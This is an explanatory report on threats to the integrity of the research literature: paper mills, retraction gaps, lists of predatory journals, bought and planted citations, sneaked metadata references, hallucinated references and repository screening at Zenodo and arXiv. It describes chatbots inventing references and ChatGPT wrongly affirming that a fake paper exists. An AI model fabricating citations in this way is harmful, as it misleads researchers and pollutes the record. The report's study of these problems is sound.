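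In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked at 36 such datasets and found signs of exploitation by paper mills in nine, including the US nutrition survey NHANES and the UK Biobank. OpenAlex held 23,005 papers from 2025 that used these nine, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast from earlier trends. Output grew 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold elsewhere, and formulaic titles became more common.

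The excess may include legitimate papers, because AI tools also help honest researchers write faster and a popular dataset can attract new users for good reasons. Spick and colleagues infer exploitation from several signs that changed together. The extra safeguards they propose for open data would also make it harder for honest researchers to use.

### What retraction does and doesn't remove

A journal can publish a retraction notice when it finds that an article is unreliable because of fraud or a serious error. The article normally stays online with a label, and its DOI still leads there. Copies saved before the retraction and records in indexes that missed the notice don't have the label. In 2023, Crossref acquired Retraction Watch's database of retractions and opened it to everyone, which made it easier to check whether an article had been retracted. The database had over 63,000 entries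 by January 2026, according to Retraction Watch (2026).

Journals have not retracted most suspected paper mill papers. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted 28.7% of those with OpenAlex records, and they expect the share to end up at around 25%. Journals should not retract every suspected paper, because suspicion does not prove fraud. But they had retracted only 34.1% of the articles with duplicated images, where something is plainly wrong with the evidence.

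Those image cases also give an idea of how long retractions take. More than 90% of the articles had come out by 2020, but roughly two-thirds were still unretracted in Richardson and colleagues' data from March 2024, most of them more than three years after publication. Journals now issue most retractions in batches of more than ten, which suggests that a paper may have to wait for an investigation of its whole group.

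Researchers go on citing retracted papers, often without mentioning the retraction, because they rely on an old copy or take the reference from someone else's list. An AI tool working from a stored copy can do the same. Papers in hijacked journals may never get a retraction notice. When someone exposes a clone, its operators often abandon the website, and the real journal can't retract an article it never published.

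### The dispute over the word "predatory"

Some journals charge for peer review that they never carry out, but people disagree about which other journals should also be called predatory.

Beall ran his list more or less alone until January 2017, when he took it offline. In 2019 a workshop of 43 experts from ten countries defined predatory journals as those that put self-interest ahead of scholarship and can be recognised by misleading information, poor editorial practice, a lack of transparency or aggressive solicitation. Šamárek and Martinek adopt this definition. It doesn't mention peer review, although most people have fake review in mind when they call a journal predatory. Outsiders rarely see a journal's reviews, so list-makers have to judge journals by what they can see.

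The screening program that Acuña's team built checks, among other things, whether a journal's editorial board has established researchers and whether its website contains many grammatical errors. A small, honest journal run by a local society, whose editors write English as a second or third language, could do badly on both. In Lius's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, Jennifer Byrne, who investigates research fraud, says that some researchers use questionable journals because they can't afford the fees elsewhere, and that good papers can appear there.

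The lists also contradict each other. Šamárek and Martinek show that 72 journals appear on both a list of predatory journals and a list of approved ones. They also describe an automatic detector, trained on such lists, that marked 44 of 50 leading business journals as suspect.

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent a paper with grave errors to 304 open-access publishers. According to The Hindu (2017), 82% of the publishers on Beall's list accepted it, which is strong evidence that Beall had identified a real problem. Nearly 45% of the publishers in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a list of approved journals, also accepted it. The DOAJ has since tightened its rules, so the 45% may no longer apply.

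The best figures on using a list as a filter come from Acuña's program, which his team trained on the DOAJ's decisions and then ran on about 15,200 open-access journals. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals* reports that it flagged 1,437, of which the team judged 1,092 questionable and 345 false alarms. It missed about 1,780 other questionable journals. A filter built on these results would remove one legitimate journal for every three questionable ones and still let through over 60% of the questionable ones. Acuña recommends using the program for a first pass and having people make the final decision, which is realistic for a librarian with a few hundred titles but much less so for somebody filtering millions of papers.

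A filter that matches titles or ISSNs also can't tell a hijacked journal from the real one, because the fake articles carry the same journal title and ISSN. It would have to check the web address or who registered the DOI. A list of bad journals does little about paper-mill papers in good journals. Richardson and colleagues estimate that only around 10% of suspected mill papers will ever be in a journal that an index has dropped.

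## Bought, planted and non-existent citations

A journal's name suggests that reviewers approved a paper, while a citation count suggests that other researchers found it useful. Citations can therefore make even a document that no journal would publish look credible. Hiring committees look at citation counts, and some AI tools may use them to choose between sources. But indexes count citations mechanically, so there are several ways to add false ones.

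### How an index counts citations

Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* breaks citation counting into four steps. The index collects documents, extracts their references, tries to match each reference to a record it already holds, and adds up the matches. Matching is the hard part because authors abbreviate journal titles, misspell names and leave things out. Matching rules that are too strict miss real citations, while rules that are too loose credit papers with references to something else.

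These steps don't test whether the citing document is any good or whether the citation is justified. Scopus at least selects journals before counting their references, but Google Scholar does not, according to *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A reference in an unreviewed upload counts as much there as one in a leading journal.

A researcher's citations are often summarized by the h-index, the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. One famous paper can't raise it much, because the other papers need citations too, but a batch of uploads can easily supply them. Suppose Elena Vasquez has four papers with 6, 3, 1 and 0 citations, and somebody uploads four short documents that each cite all four. If those citations are counted, her h-index rises from 2 to 4.

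| Paper | Citations before | Citations after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 26 |
| h-index | 2 | 4 |

Before the uploads, the h-index was 2, because two papers had at least two citations but there weren't three with at least three. Afterwards it is 4, because all four papers have at least four citations. If ten uploads each cited the same ten papers, the h-index would be at least 10, even if nobody had cited those papers before.

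Citation counts affect careers. Ibrahim and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's top universities and got 574 replies. Most respondents said they considered citation counts when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those got them mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% replied, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but Google Scholar was more popular among respondents than all the other sources combined.

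### Planted and bought citations

People have known about this weakness since at least 2010, when the computer scientist Cyril Labbé made an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, one of the most cited scientists on Google Scholar by posting meaningless texts. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) similarly used false papers to raise the citation counts of real researchers and journals.

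Ibrahim and colleagues tried it again with ChatGPT. They had it write 20 papers about fake news by a fictional author at a fictional university, and posted them on ResearchGate, OSF and another preprint server, Authorea. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations, all from the author's own papers, and an h-index of 19. This made the author the 36th most cited researcher listed under "Fake News". Authorea deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

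Anyone investigating a suspicious profile may find that some of the citing articles are gone. Ibrahim and colleagues closely examined five real researchers with very irregular citation records and found that 32% of the articles citing them had disappeared from the sites that had hosted them. It wasn't clear whether the sites or the uploaders had removed the articles.

*Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry* (Richardson, 2024) describes the best-known test of planted citations. Reese Richardson, who also led the study of paper mills and *PLOS ONE* editors, had seen a company advertise citations that came from computer-generated mathematical gibberish. He and Nick Wise listed Richardson's grandmother's cat, Larry, as the author of 12 nonsense papers and posted another 12 that each cited all of Larry's. They expected 144 citations and an h-index of 12. Google Scholar counted no citations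 for one of Larry's papers, so he got 132 citations and an h-index of 11, after about an hour's work and two weeks of waiting. Google Scholar removed Larry's papers a week later, but had not yet removed the fake papers that cited the company's customers.

Ibrahim and colleagues also bought citations for their fictional author. Techdirt's *Is Your Google Scholar Profile Looking A Bit Empty?* gives the price as $300 for 50 citations, delivered within 40 days. The citations came from five papers, four of which appeared one after another in a special issue of a chemistry journal, although the fictional author wrote about fake news. Other customers appeared to have bought citations in the same papers. One researcher had 18 identical citations in all five.

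By April 2025 a different seller was offering 100 citations for $300. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, followed that advertisement to an apparent customer whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Some came from irrelevant references in journals of the largest publishers. Many others came from two fake journals, with 385 different articles in total, that had entered Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an online index for philosophy. One article was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT. Richardson guessed from the recurring references that the operation had served dozens of customers, perhaps hundreds. PhilPapers removed both journals within about a week of his post.

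Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were already citing articles from the two journals. Richardson posted three examples from 5 May 2025. The journals seem to have existed to sell citations, so their appearance in AI answers was probably unintended.

Nobody knows how common bought citations are. Ibrahim and colleagues found 114 profiles with highly irregular records among 1.6 million on Google Scholar, but they searched only for extreme cases, and a customer who bought 50 citations a year would not have stood out. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, describes paper mills starting to sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50 as AI takes over the writing they used to sell.

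Researchers can also inflate their citation counts without buying citations. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a postdoc whose citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. Another researcher became suspicious and found that the postdoc had uploaded ten short documents to a preprint server in two days.

But a suspicious citation record doesn't prove that the researcher arranged it. The researcher who gained most from the 15 fake SSRN papers, which all cited one conference paper, told Retraction Watch that he had no part in them and had himself asked for their removal. Grischa Liebel, who traced the papers, acknowledged that someone could use fake citations to discredit a colleague. Liebel also opened the arXiv papers that Google Scholar listed as citing this researcher and could not find the references in them.

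Ibrahim and colleagues propose a warning sign similar to the h-index, in which a scientist scores n if n papers each cite them at least n times. In a large database of scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% scored 12 or lower. The five suspicious researchers scored between 23 and 45 on Google Scholar. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, because papers in a field often cite its pioneer many times. The score therefore needs to be considered together with the share of a scientist's citations that arrive in bulk, which never exceeded 20% for Nobel laureates and other highly cited scientists.

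### References that exist only in the metadata

Publishers usually send Crossref a reference list when they register a paper's DOI, and services such as Dimensions and OpenAlex copy that list instead of reading the references from the paper itself. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023) found in *Sneaked references* that some of these lists contained references that were not in the papers. They became suspicious of an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months.

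The citations came mainly from three journals of one Indian publisher. Besançon and colleagues compared the number of references on the publisher's website with the number at Crossref for 3,506 articles. Crossref listed more for 230 of them, with 5,978 extra references in total, which was 9.1% of all the references registered for the three journals. Two researchers received most of the extra citations, 3,103 and 1,564 respectively. One article had seven references, but Crossref listed 47 for it. Dimensions listed 13, none of them among the original seven.

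Not all of the 5,978 were planted. One article's list of 150 references had been registered twice, and another list of 27 four times. Carelessness can explain these duplicates but not thousands of unrelated references to the same two people.

A later case was much larger. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) reports 80,205 such references in 2,782 Crossref records from a single journal, all to articles in that journal. One article received at least 6,059. Dimensions credited it with about 1,700 citations and OpenAlex with about 1,800, so both services had counted many of the references, though not all. Besançon and colleagues saw no reason to blame that article's authors.

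A careful reader can notice an irrelevant reference at the end of a paper, but finding one that exists only in the metadata requires comparing the paper's reference list with its Crossref record. This comparison is difficult to automate. When Besançon and colleagues compared only the number of references in each, they overcounted planted references by 7% because their software had missed some of the real references in the PDFs.

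### References to works that do not exist

Bought citations usually point to a real paper, unlike the references that chatbots make up. Early in 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, who helped discover the metadata trick, got an alert that a dental journal had cited him. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed it as a *Nature* paper and gave a DOI that did not lead to it. One of the dental paper's authors blamed a suggestion from ChatGPT, and the journal corrected the reference.

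Two large audits in 2026 tried to measure how often this happens. Yin's team took its 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN and PubMed Central, and searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. About 95% matched straight away. The team removed references to things like news articles, corrected badly extracted titles, and then looked up the remaining 1.54% in Google Scholar.

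Some references had always failed such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. The team therefore measured the failure rate before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and counted only the increase since then, without labelling any single reference as hallucinated. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

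The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is partly a forecast, since the data end in August and the team extended the growth curve to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a 10% sample of recent papers and must have scaled up the result. The total can also count a false reference twice if an author keeps it when a bioRxiv preprint becomes a journal article. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because the matching allows small differences in titles. In its Yin supplement, the team reports that it checked 100 unmatched references from each source by hand and that the results agreed with the estimates.

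Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them than like paper mills inventing whole bibliographies. The real researchers whom Yin's team could identify in the invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

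Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces much of the letter, the audit covered 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. For the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, Topaz's team checked whether the number led to the paper described. An AI model then filtered out ordinary mistakes. If the team could not find the described paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, it counted the reference as fabricated. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

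The letter says the fabrication rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. The 56.9 evidently counts fabricated references rather than affected papers, because the letter also says that one paper in 277 was affected in early 2026, which is about 36 per 10,000. The two figures agree if affected papers had about 1.6 fabricated references on average, which is close to the average of 1.4 for the whole period.

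| | Yin's team | Topaz's team | Naddaf and Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, from three preprint servers and PubMed Central | 2.5 million, all from PubMed Central | About 4,000, from five large publishers |
| References checked | All with a usable title | Only those with a PubMed number | All by software, then the 100 most suspicious papers by hand |
| What counts | The increase in unmatched titles since ChatGPT | A described paper that is in none of four databases | A cited work the journalists could not find |
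| Result | 0.21% to 1.91% of references (August 2025) | 57 references per 10,000 papers (early 2026) | 65 papers, about 1.6% (2025) |

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two large audits and treats both as evidence of a widespread problem. Both audits date the sharpest rise to mid-2024, but their counts differ widely, even in PubMed Central, which both cover. Yin's team estimates 8,140 hallucinated references there for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Yin's rate per reference checked is about 20 times higher.

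The main reason is probably that Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed number. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will often have no number. The letter describes the excluded 23% as mostly websites, books and similar material, but invented articles would end up in the same group. The team also judged references one at a time and discarded doubtful cases. Reviewers agreed with 91% of its findings in a sample, but nobody measured how many fabrications it missed. Yin's method could overcount if authors had other reasons to cite more obscure works after 2022, though the hand checks make a large error unlikely. Topaz's figures are best read as a minimum for biomedicine, and Yin's as the better estimate of the total.

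The journalists' result falls between the two. They found an invalid reference in 1.6% of papers, about seven times Topaz's figure of one in 458 for 2025. If the same share held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would have an invalid reference. The journalists probably missed some, because they checked only the 100 papers that the software ranked as most suspicious.

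Computer science has more detailed counts for single conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one non-existent reference, half of them from the most recent conference. Definitions vary, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts references that give a real title with a substantially wrong list of authors, which a search by title would miss.

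Automatic checks produce many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references by hand. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved, because the software had misread references in the PDFs. Yin's team subtracts the error rate from before ChatGPT, which largely avoids this problem if the rate of misreading has stayed the same.

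Journals and preprint servers stop some of these references. Yin's team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past arXiv's moderators, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints are still there when a journal publishes the paper. Naddaf and Quill quote a more hopeful finding from the company that supplied their software: submissions to publishers contain about ten times as many problem references as published work. Both could be true, because the 85.3% covers only papers that journals eventually published and leaves out any that an editor rejected for false references.

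Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### How a non-existent work gets its own record

Tay explains that when a reference matches none of Google Scholar's records, Google Scholar may create a new entry from it, with the label "[CITATION]". This is useful for real works it has no copy of, such as an old printed book, but it can also happen with a work that doesn't exist. The non-existent work's entry then has a title, authors, a year and a citation count, and only the label and the missing link suggest that anything is wrong.

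A researcher who checks a doubtful reference in Google Scholar may find this entry and conclude that the work is real. If the researcher then cites the work, its citation count goes up, and the entry looks more convincing to the next person who checks.

Tay describes a non-existent paper that has 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original mistake by confusing two similar papers. Tay doesn't fully trust those dates, because the citing papers were poor. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, he got a firm but false answer that it existed, along with a journal page that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but only by finding a social media post that had exposed it.

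There is good evidence that non-existent works get entries in Google Scholar. Ibrahim and colleagues put references to papers they had never written into some of their test documents, and Google Scholar listed those papers and counted their citations. Yin's team found that references with some trace in Google Scholar but no traceable publication became much more common from mid-2024 in all four of its sources. Such a trace can be a title that appears in only one indexed paper, which might be the paper that invented it. Some of the works may also be real but hard to find.

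There is much less evidence that the entries cause further citations. The reference in the 43 citing papers could have come from Google Scholar, from another of those papers, or from chatbots that made similar mistakes, and Tay can't say how many came from each. Nobody seems to have tracked non-existent works over time to see whether those with an entry get more citations than those without.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many academic AI tools rely on, appear not to create entries from unmatched references. Tay considers this an important safeguard. However, loose matching can still attach a false reference to a similar real paper and raise that paper's citation count.

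Language models might also learn non-existent references from the papers they train on. Yin's team expects this to happen and Tay thinks any single false reference is too rare in the training data to have much effect, but neither has tested this.

If the loop does work, it will be harder for audits to detect. Yin's team counts a reference as genuine if its title appears in at least three Google Scholar records, because a real but obscure work could easily leave such traces. A non-existent paper can therefore be counted as genuine once three other papers have cited it.

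## What repositories and indexes screen out

A paper like the Vasquez one passes through a repository or preprint server, a DOI registration agency and an index before it appears in search results. Each screens out some material, but they check for different things, and some check only after the paper is public.

### Zenodo's rules and how it applies them

Zenodo's rules prohibit far more than its upload form blocks. Its page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* bars promotional material, bulk uploads by publishers who want to avoid paying for DOIs, and content from journals that fabricate editorial boards or have no verifiable review process. An older version of the page mentioned machine-generated text only as one kind of non-research content. Since April 2026, the page has listed AI-generated content without a verifiable research basis as a separate category.

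A companion page, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, lists the uses of AI that Zenodo allows and prohibits. Depositors may use AI to edit, translate, write code, analyse data or search the literature, as long as they check the results. They may not prompt a chatbot for a paper and upload the output with no further research, present synthetic data as real, or upload AI-generated content in bulk. Zenodo expects them to disclose substantial AI use, but does not remove a record solely because that disclosure is missing.

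The Vasquez paper clearly breaks these rules, because nobody ran the experiment, but a moderator may not be able to tell that from the file. The policy lists warning signs such as fabricated references, internal contradictions and speculation presented as an established finding. A careful forger can avoid the first two, and recognising the third takes some knowledge of the field. Zenodo's moderators "are not domain experts" and can't evaluate scientific quality, according to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*.

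Zenodo's automatic classifier first approves users, blocks them or refers them to moderators. It combines rules of thumb, open data sources and machine learning models that Zenodo trained on content people had already labelled. Zenodo's *AI Usage Notice v1.0* states that the system runs entirely in CERN's data centre without involving any companies, and that Zenodo trains its models on published metadata such as titles and descriptions, not on uploaded files. If the spam model also uses only metadata to judge new uploads, it does not check their methods sections.

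*What can I do to avoid spam detection?* advises honest depositors to use an institutional email address, a specific title, a full abstract, ORCID numbers, and links to related work and grants. Zenodo gets very little spam from institutional addresses, so the address is a useful clue, but a fraudster can easily supply most of the rest. An independent researcher's deposit with a Gmail address and a two-line abstract may well look more suspicious than a well-prepared fake.

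Nielsen (2022), in *Fighting spam - safe listing*, explained that Zenodo would rank uploads from new users at the bottom of its search results until a person had reviewed the user, which it planned to do at least once every business day. Zenodo started its list of trusted users with everybody who had logged in through ORCID or the software site GitHub, where anyone can open an account, and users whose uploads a Zenodo community had accepted. It now also keeps search engines from indexing uploads by users who are not on the list. These measures work well against spammers who want clicks but do much less to stop someone who wants a DOI, because Zenodo still issues one instantly, before any review.

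In the spring of 2026, Zenodo received 1,655 records under two false journal titles, even though its older rules already excluded fake journals. The classifier and the moderators can therefore miss a lot.

Zenodo's EU Open Research Repository has stricter entry rules. Its *Curation policy* limits it to work that EU research programmes have funded. Software compares each record's title and description with the official description of the grant, and human curators then verify the submission. An EU grant is much harder to fake than an author's name, but the check doesn't establish that the results are right, and most researchers don't have an EU grant.

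The DOI agencies add little to these checks. According to Lyrasis, a library organisation, DataCite's policy allows repositories to register DOIs only for content they are responsible for. But Zenodo makes uploaders responsible for their content, and under its *Terms of Use v1.3* CERN has no obligation to monitor uploads or investigate complaints about them. The person responsible for the Vasquez paper would be whoever opened the account, perhaps under an invented name.

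### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv looks at papers before it posts them. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, and new submitters usually need an endorsement from an established author. This is more than a repository like Zenodo does.

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) gives his examples, which include a reference to a work that doesn't exist and a leftover chatbot comment, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary. After the ban, Dietterich said, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will.

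arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder rule to the CERN Courier (2026). arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and will typically lift the requirement after three such papers. An algorithm identifies suspect submissions, and readers can report papers that got through. All co-authors are normally responsible, unless somebody added them without their consent. If a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv will leave it to the collaboration to find and punish the person who submitted it.

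Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. Yin's audit of non-existent references implies thousands of offending manuscripts a year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. He argues that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the others have little reason to change. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If one in a hundred contained clear evidence of unchecked AI output, staff would have about 300 cases from that month. Sigurðsson confirms that the growing number of papers held for review is already a major strain on staff and moderators.

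Anna Abalkina, who tracks hijacked journals, welcomes the ban because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. The ban is likely to work better against carelessness than against fraud. A year without arXiv is a serious loss in physics or computer science, so even patchy enforcement could persuade a career researcher to spend ten minutes checking a bibliography. A paper mill has less to fear because it can run its references through a checker, delete the chatbot's comments and submit under different names.

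Others object that the ban is unfair. In ScienceAlert, Vitomir Kovanovic of Adelaide University points out that a paper may have dozens of authors who each trust the others' parts, and that arXiv doesn't ban people for poor evidence or illogical arguments. He suggests having AI check every reference list and a person review the doubtful references. The earlier audits show that automated checking is feasible but produces many false alarms, so the human review would take a lot of work.

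Sigurðsson says the difficulty is testing and deploying such tools, because they have a short useful life as AI changes and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

### Inclusive and selective indexes

A paper that a repository or preprint server has accepted still has to get into an index. Google Scholar and OpenAlex try to include as much as they can, whereas Scopus, Web of Science and the DOAJ choose which journals to cover.

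| Index | Who decides | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Software | Documents on the sites it crawls that look like scholarly papers |
| OpenAlex | Software | Records from Crossref, DataCite and thousands of repositories |
| Scopus | A board of subject experts, with Elsevier's staff | Journals that pass a review of their policies, content and standing |
| Web of Science | Its own editors | Journals that meet 24 quality criteria, with further tests for its best-known lists |
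| DOAJ | Staff and volunteers | Open-access journals that meet its rules on peer review, licensing and transparency |

Google Scholar's instructions for website owners are mostly about format. A paper should have a title in large type at the top of the first page, the authors' names below it, and a section headed "References" at the end, all of which a chatbot can produce.

Inclusive indexes are useful because they cover books, theses, work in languages other than English, and journals too small or poorly funded to get through a selection process. They also show new research months before a journal publishes it. A selective index would leave out the self-deposited version of the Vasquez paper, but also a sound preprint by an unknown researcher.

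Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) conducted the best-known study of what inclusive indexing lets in, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*. They searched Google Scholar for two phrases that ChatGPT often used at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They read the results and excluded papers that disclosed the use of ChatGPT or had a legitimate reason to quote it, such as studies of chatbots. In the remaining 139 papers, the use of ChatGPT was undisclosed and probably deceptive. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the selective indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers, mostly preprints.

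About 57% of the 139 papers dealt with health, the environment or computing, and Haider and colleagues worry that somebody could use such papers to influence policy debates. Many had copies on several sites, including ResearchGate and repositories, which makes them hard to withdraw.

The study shows that these papers get into Google Scholar, but not how common they are. The search could find only papers whose authors had failed to delete certain obvious phrases, which newer models rarely produce, so the 139 papers it found could be a small fraction of the total. The study also doesn't show that anyone planned to manipulate policy, since a student in a hurry could leave in the same phrases.

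The 19 papers in indexed journals are a reason for caution about selective indexes. Scopus and Web of Science assess journals, and once they accept one, they normally take in its articles without judging each one. An article by a corrupt guest editor gets in with the rest. By April 2025, investigators had flagged hundreds of papers that used AI without disclosing it, according to a news item in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

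Selective indexes do remove journals later. Scopus, for example, covered some of the journals on one broker's list and later dropped a third of those. But an index may keep the articles it collected before dropping a journal, so an author can keep the listing he or she paid for.

### Retraction data and the Problematic Paper Screener

Other tools check individual papers for problems after publication. The Retraction Watch Database, which Crossref now distributes, lists the DOI of each retracted article with the DOI of its retraction notice, a date and the reasons. Its staff collect notices from journals' websites and other sources because publishers often fail to report retractions to Crossref. Since January 2025 the entries have also been available through Crossref's public interface, so a program that looks up an article's DOI there can also retrieve the record of its retraction.

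Checking the database is much better than asking a chatbot. According to a headline in a November 2025 edition of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*, a study found AI unreliable at identifying retracted papers. But the database can only list papers that someone has retracted. Nobody has to retract a self-deposit, and a predatory journal has little reason to retract anything. A program that looks only at retractions therefore can't distinguish the Vasquez paper from a sound article.

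The Problematic Paper Screener, built by Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov, looks for suspicious papers that nobody has retracted. It searches the scholarly database Dimensions for signs of fabricated or plagiarised text. The best known are "tortured phrases", which appear when someone runs another person's text through software that replaces words with synonyms to fool a plagiarism detector. Examples include "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". Other detectors look for computer-generated nonsense papers and for papers that cite retracted work.

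The screener lists suspect papers, which volunteers then read, often posting what they find on PubPeer. A tortured phrase is strong evidence because hardly any researcher would write one by accident. But a modern language model can reword a paper in normal English, so the screener is most useful for older papers from paper mills and will probably miss a growing share of new ones.

### The account Zenodo removed in June 2026

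Screening can also remove things that should have stayed. On 19 June 2026 Zenodo closed the account behind the Crimson Hexagonal Archive, a large network of interlinked texts, and removed its records. *Loud Exclusion at Repository Scale* (Sharks, 2026) gives the account holder's version. The removal covered about 870 works with more than 1,060 DOIs, since Zenodo gives each version of a work its own DOI.

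In its email, as Sharks quotes it, Zenodo called the submissions "substantially AI-generated without a verifiable research basis" and said the decision was final. Sharks objects that Zenodo did not say which records it had examined, whether it had used a sample or a classifier, or how each record broke the rules. The account also held work by other people, including a published poet and two musicians, who say they got no notice.

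Sharks also complains that the public notice gave a different reason, "Content out of scope for repository". This objection is weak, because Zenodo's content page lists AI-generated material without a research basis as out of scope. The public reason is the broader category.

In defence of the archive's contents, Sharks describes a dataset of 176 timestamped captures of Google's AI Overviews, with their exact text, that had been downloaded more than 1,000 times. The dataset appears to fit Zenodo's exception for research on generative models, provided its record explained the method. The theoretical papers are harder to assess. Sharks says that they cite outside scholarship and went through criticism by several AI models, but Zenodo asks for research by humans, and criticism by AI models doesn't meet that requirement.

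Sharks sorts the works into six categories and considers all six within Zenodo's scope. The word counts given for these categories total about 860,000, but the whole archive has 3.4 million words, so about three-quarters of the text is unaccounted for. Sharks also concedes that the poems and songs might reasonably be out of scope, and says they were the part written without AI.

Zenodo does not appear to have answered in public. Its blog posts from May to September 2026 deal with slow performance, a security error and new features. A talk abstract from CERN (2025) on running Zenodo describes AI-generated content that makes it harder to tell legitimate research from sophisticated fabrication. *What happens with spam you find?* says that Zenodo blocks anyone who submits spam and usually removes everything else they uploaded, though it isn't clear that Zenodo handled this account as spam.

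There is a practical case for judging whole accounts. At ten minutes a record, a moderator would need 145 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read 870 works, and somebody with a chatbot can produce another 870 in less time. Zenodo could not keep up if it had to justify every removal in detail.

But it could have given some reasons without reading everything. If the email had named 20 records and the rule each one broke, Sharks would have had something specific to dispute, and outsiders could have judged whether the decision was sound. arXiv promises in its enforcement rules to explain the violation in writing in every case. Zenodo's *What if I was wrongly blocked for spam?* admits that both automatic and manual moderation make mistakes, and offers to restore legitimate research. The email called the decision final, which is hard to reconcile with that offer.

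Sharks also raises the concern that a wrong decision by the classifier could make further wrong decisions more likely, because Zenodo trains the classifier on the spam it removes. This is a known problem with systems that learn from their own past judgments, and successful appeals are one way to correct it. Sharks presents the concern as a hypothesis and acknowledges not knowing whether this account's records were in the training data.

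In February 2026, two other users complained on Zenodo's public issue tracker that it had blocked their accounts, one of them after the user uploaded a paper on theoretical physics. These complaints are not evidence of how often Zenodo blocks accounts wrongly, because spammers can complain too, and Zenodo has not published an error rate.

### What remains after a removal

Zenodo can take down a file, but nobody can delete its DOI. According to DataCite's *DOI Persistence*, a repository can instead change the DOI's state from "findable" to "registered", which removes the record from DataCite's search page and public interface. The repository also points the DOI to a "tombstone", a page that says the item is gone. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends that the page give a full citation and the reason for the removal. Anyone who followed an old reference to the Vasquez paper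 would then find this warning instead of the PDF.

According to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025), Zenodo has let depositors delete their own records within 30 days since December 2025, and it automatically creates a tombstone for each deleted record. Older instructions to the contrary are out of date. Someone can therefore upload a false paper, wait for other services to copy it, and delete the original.

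Sharks reports that many of the removed records returned only HTTP 410, the web's code for "gone", while others had a proper tombstone, a page about the specific work. The code is correct, but *Tombstone pages*, a guide from Sweden's SND, recommends sending it together with a tombstone. Without one, a reader who follows an old citation can't tell whether the work was fraudulent, out of scope or withdrawn by its author.

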